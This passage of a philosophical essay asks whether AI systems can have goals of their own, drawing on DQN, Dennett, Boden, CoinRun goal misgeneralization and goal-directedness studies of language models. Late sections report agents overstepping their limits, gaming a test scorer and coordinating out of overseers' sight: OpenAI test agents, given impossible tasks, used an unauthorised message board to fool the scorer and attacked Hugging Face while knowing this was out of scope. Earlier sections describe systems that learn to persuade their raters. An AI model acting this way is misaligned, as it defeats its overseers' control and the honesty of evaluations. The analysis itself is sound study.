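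Reinforcement learning differs in two ways. The system gets a reward instead of the correct answer, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It had to learn that a move that scores nothing can still be worth making if it leads to a position where a high score is possible. To do this, it kept an estimate of how much reward would follow from each move, and corrected the estimate by an error:

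error = R + γ × (estimate for the best next move) − (estimate for the move just made)

Here R is the reward just received and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing, but using it to open a door scores 100 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, start all the estimates at zero, and let the program correct each estimate by the full error. When it first opens the door, the error is 100 + 0 − 0 = 100, so its estimate for opening the door becomes 100. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 0 = 90, so its estimate for picking up the key becomes 90. If it can instead take a coin that scores 10 points and leads to nothing else, it will now choose the key.

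Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and thinks a system is an agent only if its learning is sensitive to how one output makes later rewards possible. DQN meets this condition, but AlexNet doesn't. Neither does a program that plans well but relies entirely on a model its programmer supplied, because it hasn't learned anything. In 2022 he also excluded language models that had only learned to predict the next word, since their outputs during training don't affect what they see next. But he noted that developers were already training some language models further by reinforcement learning.

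On Butlin's account, agency depends on a system's history. If engineers used supervised learning to train another network to copy DQN's moves, he wouldn't count the copy as an agent, even if it played identically. He would still count DQN as an agent after its engineers had stopped it from learning, although Kenton and colleagues' test generally excludes frozen policies.

It seems odd that one of two programs that always make the same moves could be an agent and the other not. But Butlin's account is less arbitrary than making the printing press's agency depend on a royal minister's secret plans, because DQN's learning explains why it makes the moves it does, whereas the minister's plans explain nothing about how a press works. A more serious problem is that Butlin also has to deny agency to a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp. He accepts this, but many people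 would find it hard to believe of someone who moved and talked like any other adult.

DQN's engineers chose the score as its reward. So even if Butlin is right that DQN has a goal, someone who agrees with Fourie or Rehak will reply that the goal is still the engineers'.

### The robot that guards its sleeping owner

Dennett (1988) answers this reply with a story in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. You could put it somewhere with a good supply of sunlight and water, but it would be stuck there if somebody built a motorway across the site. So you build a giant robot that can move, and hibernate inside it.

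Since you can't steer the robot while you are asleep, it has to run itself. It must find energy, detect danger and deal with other people's robots, which may be competitors or allies. It must also set its own priorities in situations you never imagined. Some of its projects may last a century, and they may even work against you, for instance if another robot persuades yours to abandon its mission.

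Many philosophers would say that the robot's goals are only derived from yours. Dennett replies that our goals would then be derived too. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes people as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection gave us our basic desires because they helped our ancestors' genes to persist, but people can pursue other goals instead, as they do when they use contraception. If a goal can't be our own because it came from whatever made us, then we have no goals of our own. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett wrote that he was surprised when philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical, because the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

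One objection is that natural selection isn't a maker, because unlike the robot's owner, it has no goals from which ours could derive. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight, but he thinks it can still favour a design for a particular reason, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make.

The objection also has an awkward consequence for Ernie. Diana had a purpose in creating him. If a goal is derived whenever a maker had a purpose in mind, then Ernie has no goals of his own, while an exact double whose parents conceived him without any plan has them. Yet the two men would want the same things for the same reasons.

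Dretske gave a different reply in a letter that Dennett quotes. He thought an artefact couldn't have thoughts with a meaning of their own when it was built, but might acquire them later by learning, as the robot could in its first years of service. Dennett objected that natural selection also works by trial and error, so if learning can give a state a meaning of its own, evolution should be able to as well. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest before it has had a chance to learn anything. This behaviour clearly has a reason, though it is less clear how far the reason is the chick's own.

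Dennett's position also has a drawback, because it puts people and robots on the same level partly by making human thoughts less definite than they seem to us. He imagines moving an American drinks machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas because they have the same size and weight as US quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa" because the machine's new owners use it to detect Panamanian coins. He thinks the meaning of our own thoughts similarly depends on what evolution selected them for, and that sometimes there is no fact about which of two things we mean.

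### How much independence is enough?

Perhaps a goal can be partly one's own and partly someone else's. The cognitive scientist Boden (1993) argued in *Autonomy and Artificiality* that autonomy comes in degrees and has three dimensions. A creature has more autonomy if its behaviour depends on inner mechanisms shaped by its past and not just on its present surroundings, if those mechanisms arose by themselves instead of being imposed from outside, and if it can reflect on them or change them selectively.

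An ant whose path winds only because it keeps meeting obstacles scores low on the dimension about the past. The survival robot scores much higher, because its experience affects how it responds. It may also score well on the dimension about reflection, if it can review its plans. People will disagree about whether its mechanisms arose by themselves, since somebody designed the robot but not most of what it later learned.

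That dimension comes closest to independence from a maker, but even here the maker's intention is a poor guide to how independent an agent is. One of Boden's examples is a computer simulation of flocking. Each simulated bird follows three rules: it keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours, and moves towards the middle of them. When the flock comes to an obstacle, it splits and rejoins on the other side, although the rules apply only to individual birds. Boden points out that programmers often don't foresee such behaviour. But Craig Reynolds, who wrote the program, was trying to produce a flock, so self-organised behaviour can also be what the programmer intended.

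Boden (2008) later warned in *Autonomy* that the word "autonomy" had become popular without becoming clear, and that people trying to clarify it might not agree. Her three dimensions help show what each side still has to explain, but they don't determine how much autonomy is enough.

Those who think a machine's goals can never be its own have to explain why a designer's influence rules this out when the influence of parents, breeders and natural selection doesn't. They could point out that an engineer chooses a machine's goals much more precisely than parents choose a child's, but Diana was more precise than any engineer. They could instead say that machines aren't alive or conscious. That may be a good reason, but it concerns what machines are like rather than where their goals came from.

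Those who think a machine's goals can be its own have to explain when this happens. Dennett's argument shows at most that having a maker doesn't prevent it. If there were no further requirement, keeping a room at 20 degrees would be the thermostat's own goal. Learning is one possible requirement, but DQN learned a great deal and could never question whether the score was worth having. Boden's dimension of reflection suggests a stronger requirement, that a thing must be able to reconsider a goal in light of its other goals. The farmer's daughter who goes to sea can do this, and she could equally have reconsidered and stayed on the farm as her parents wanted.

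Suppose two survival robots reach the year 2400. One has a corroded compass and walks into the sea with its owner asleep inside. The other has had several chances to join an alliance of robots that have abandoned their sleepers, but after comparing what it would gain with what would happen to its owner, it wakes her on the agreed date. The first robot has departed much further from its owner's intentions, but the second has the better claim to goals of its own.

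## Do today's AI systems differ from presses and germs?

Nobody has built Dennett's survival robot, but companies now run AI systems that work through long tasks without anyone guiding them. Some scholars still think the models inside these systems are more like a printing press than like Dennett's robot.

### Large models as a successor to print

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without having heard about it. A language model also sums up an enormous amount of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with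 thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

On this view, a chatbot seems like an agent for much the same reason a character in a story does. People find large social systems hard to think about, so they imagine somebody behind them, as when they say the market is nervous.

Farrell and colleagues distinguish what a technology is from the effects it has. Steam power changed culture without being a cultural technology, and Wikipedia is a cultural technology whose effects may be limited. They think large models might change society as much as print did, but they don't take this as a reason to call the models agents.

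Farrell, Shalizi and their two co-authors deny that large models are agents. They say that people and other animals can perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals, while large models only sample and generate text and images. They accept that an artificial system could in principle have these abilities, but they don't think that making the present kind of model larger would supply them. Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

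### Putting a model in a loop

One reply is that the model is only a part of many current systems. Engineers often connect it to tools in a loop:

1. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code.
2. The model produces text that names a tool and specifies how to use it.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to a record of the task so far.
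4. The model receives the whole record and produces the next step, until it gives a final answer or the program stops it.

Suppose an AI system is asked to repair a website. It runs a test, reads the error message, changes a line of code and runs the test again. If the test still fails, it tries a different change. A press that smudges a page doesn't detect the smudge or try another way to print the page.

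*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* quotes two definitions that separate agents from other systems. The AI company Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which a language model directs its own use of tools and controls how it does a task. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks a system is clearly an agent if it plans, uses tools and works through many steps, and clearly not one if it only prompts a model once.

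A model can be a summary of human writing and also, inside a loop, select and correct steps towards a result. Farrell and colleagues could answer that the loop adds very little, because it is a short program that passes text back and forth, and the model still only continues the text as a person might have. But if the record ends with a failed test, a good continuation is whatever a competent programmer would try next, and when the loop carries out that step, the website may start working.

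Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as something designers can try to leave out. They define it as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain events and estimate probabilities without acting on the world. If they are right, some AI systems can be agents and others not, so there is no single answer for AI in general. They also propose safeguards in case their system begins to behave like an agent anyway, so they don't assume that a system lacks agency just because its designers wanted it to.

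### Four kinds of unintended outcome

When an AI system does something its maker didn't intend, the explanation usually belongs to one of four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | A chatbot invents a court case | The system lacks some knowledge or ability |
| Misuse | A swindler uses a chatbot to write fake emails from a bank | The user wanted the result |
| Exploiting a badly specified objective | A system learns to persuade the people who rate its answers, whether or not the answers are right | The objective rewarded something its designers didn't want |
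| Competent pursuit of an accidental goal | A game-playing program skilfully heads for the wrong place | Training instilled a different goal from the intended one |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with a badly specified objective. The designers wanted correct answers but rewarded human evaluators' approval. This feedback made the AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but not better at giving correct answers.

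An AI system can learn an accidental goal even if its designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and differ only in new situations. The designers then cannot tell from training which goal the system has learned.

Errors and misuse are weak evidence about whether a system is an agent. The invented court case doesn't show that the chatbot was trying to achieve anything, and the swindler's aims explain the fake emails. A chatbot that makes mistakes or helps a swindler might still be an agent, as a clumsy dog or an attack dog is, but we would need other evidence. The last two kinds are relevant because they may result partly from the system selecting actions to bring about some outcome.

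Unintended effects in AI systems don't prove agency either. Karl Sims's simulated creatures exploited a badly specified objective by growing tall and falling over, but they never corrected their fall. We still have to check whether a system corrects what it does.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests a way to tell incompetence from a wrong goal. If a system plans by predicting the results of its actions, better predictions should usually reduce failures caused by incompetence, but may worsen those caused by a wrong goal. Suppose a delivery robot keeps leaving parcels at the wrong house. A clearer map will help if the robot is misreading its current one, but if it has learned to deliver to green doors, it will just use the clearer map to reach the wrong house faster.

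### The player that ran past the coin

The best-known example of an accidental goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, but the levels otherwise varied too much for the network to memorise a series of moves.

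The researchers then moved the coin to random places within reach and let the network play without further training. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going for the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so nothing had corrected the network for learning to go to the end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network became much better at going for it.

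They found similar results in other games. In one, a player earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the player routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

It's less clear that the CoinRun network had the goal of reaching the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues define an accidental goal partly by Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, but they made that comparison in a simpler grid world, not in CoinRun. We may not predict the player's moves much better by assuming that the network wants to reach the right-hand end than by assuming that it runs right and jumps over whatever is in the way. We would learn more from a level where the only route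 to the end began by going left. The network also may not have had a single goal, because the part that estimated future rewards had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that chose the moves.

The same network ran to the end of an ordinary level, where it got the coin as the researchers intended, and to the end of an altered level, where the coin had been moved and the network often missed it. If the network was pursuing a goal in the altered level, it was presumably pursuing the same goal in the ordinary one.

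In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment, confirmed the result and found a way to prevent it. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the player learned to go for it wherever it was.

*CoinRun* (2023) shows that accidental collisions can look like partial success. After training on 100,000 levels, a standard player collected the moved coin more than half the time. But a player that couldn't see the coin collected it 55.5 per cent of the time, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The standard player did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps only because it was better at staying alive. Another system, which kept learning in the altered levels without receiving any reward there, went back for the coin in a situation where the standard player stayed stuck.

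*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes a more general approach, training the player on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. This can expose a wrong goal without the designers having to guess it, if the training software can produce a level where pursuing that goal leads to a bad score.

### How goal-directed are language models?

CoinRun players were small networks that learned one game. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the goal-directedness of language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They defined it as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed if it does as well as its abilities allow:

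goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could average 18 centimetres by measuring as carefully as it can, but averages 17. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested the necessary skills separately, for example by asking it only to find the height of a block.

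Most of the models scored below 1. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor arrangement without taking them. This unintended result came from too little goal-directedness.

Everitt and colleagues also made a tower of blocks collapse while a model was building it, and recorded whether the model started again or gave up. Models that rebuilt more tended to score higher on the main tasks, although the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern.

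The test covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may lack persistence, or it may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly. Companies have released much more capable models since Everitt and colleagues ran the test in March and April 2025, so it is mainly useful as an example of how to measure goal-directedness without asking what anyone intended.

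Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it found its way through grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid didn't significantly affect how well it did. They used the model's internal activity to recover a rough map of the grid, including approximately where the model was and where it had to go. They could also recover some of the moves it was about to make. Its actions mostly fitted the map. So Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation looks doubtful for this model, though a rough map isn't evidence of a conscious decision.

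### Can a system with fixed weights adapt?

Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, a system counts as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. The test generally excludes networks that have stopped learning. That seems to rule out most language models in use, because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed during a task.

But the model's input changes at each step to include a record of what it has done and what happened, so it can respond to a failure without any change in its weights. It is therefore more like the toy car policy that learned to try the wheel before setting off than the one that keeps turning the wrong way.

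Arghal and colleagues tested something close to this. In one kind of grid, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it collected the key every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model collected it in only 17 per cent of runs. The model's weights were the same in both cases, but whether it collected the key depended mostly on whether the key was useful.

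Its behaviour didn't follow this completely. In the grids without a door, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. It seems to have had some tendency to move towards keys even when they had no use, rather like the player that collected too many of them. Arghal and colleagues had also explained in the prompt what keys and doors do, so the model didn't have to discover this.

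Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues' *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) offers an account of how a model with fixed weights can stick to a goal. The researchers gave language models programming tasks with several parts and looked for signs of which part a model would do next. In their main model, they found 122 attention heads, small components that pick out relevant parts of the earlier text, whose output represented the next part of the task. They could usually read this representation a few words or symbols before the model began that part. When they copied it into a program in another programming language, the model often carried out the same operation there in different code.

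According to Sen Sharma and colleagues, the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with what it has written so far and does what remains. It doesn't seem to carry the goal forward from one word to the next, as a person might. When the researchers changed what the components involved took from the task description halfway through, the model could switch to a different operation. They also found that models of the size they studied did not reliably persist when they met unexpected obstacles.

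Whether this counts as adapting depends on what we count as the system. The weights alone don't adapt, but people use the model together with its record and tools, and that larger system can change what it does when something stops working. A system can adapt even if the rule for choosing its next step from the record never changes. Samuel's draughts program learned, although the rule for adjusting its weights stayed the same.

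A more direct test would be to swap the effects of two commands halfway through a task, without telling the model, and see whether it noticed and adjusted how it used them. Everitt and colleagues ran a weaker test. In some tasks, each action the model chose had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. Two models still used their building skills about as fully as they could, but a system can handle random errors by correcting individual failures, without changing its whole strategy as swapped commands would require.

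### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. "AI agent" is the industry's name for such systems, whether or not they are agents in the sense at issue here. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

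Many of the AI agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a short summary with the same title that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

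OpenAI did not direct the attack. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's conclusion that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But neither the lack of human direction nor the scale of the attack distinguishes the incident from the Morris worm.

The better evidence is how the AI agents responded to obstacles. They tried several ways to fool the scorer, shared what they learned and divided up the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others useful information. When the worm failed to get into a computer by one route, it only tried the other routes Morris had given it.

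They also acted on a mistaken belief. Early on, they found a way to cheat that would apparently have worked, but they didn't rely on it because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Someone who knew only how the scorer really worked would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To explain the attack, we need to know what they were trying to achieve and what they wrongly thought was in the way. Dennett would recommend the intentional stance for this kind of case.

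This evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and a total of six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the reading to AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. A system's written reasoning may also leave out some of what led to its behaviour. But the messages and the attempts to fool the scorer are evidence too, so the account of the attack doesn't depend on taking that reasoning at face value.

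The AI agents therefore had a good deal of independence of control, and would have had just as much if OpenAI had secretly ordered the attack.

### Whose goals did they pursue?

The evidence about goals is much less clear. OpenAI wanted the AI agents to attempt the tasks within certain limits. According to the Greek Newsbeast report *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, and nearly all of those that did joined in anyway. So they weren't simply pursuing the goal OpenAI intended.

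OpenAI's agents may have been pursuing a passing score. In that case, the problem was mostly a badly specified objective, because OpenAI used a score to measure success and the agents could achieve it without doing what the company wanted. Or training may have accidentally instilled a more general goal, such as getting past any obstacle to finishing a task. Newsbeast reports that the agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, took this as a sign that the problem may have deeper roots. The cheating is consistent with an accidental goal, but also with a general interest in high scores.

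Neither explanation shows that the goal was the AI agents' own. They would have a better claim to it if they could reconsider it. They reconsidered their methods many times, but the published findings contain little evidence that they could reconsider the goal. If a few of them declined to join the attack because they judged it out of bounds, those few came closest to weighing one goal against another, and they were also the ones that did what OpenAI wanted.

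The incident counts against the view of Farrell and colleagues, though it doesn't refute it. They could compare the message board to a bureaucracy, which also divides up work and can produce results none of its members intended. But they say bureaucracies and markets work only because the people in them can perceive the world, revise their beliefs and set new goals. On the message board, AI systems took the place of those people, and at least some revised their plans in response to what they found. Farrell and Shalizi's denial that large models are "self-motivated" is easier to defend, since a system can be very good at overcoming obstacles to a goal without having chosen that goal.

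We could learn more about the goal by giving the same models another impossible task and promising full marks for reporting that it was impossible. A system whose only goal was a high score should make the report and stop. If it kept trying to break in, it probably had another goal as well.
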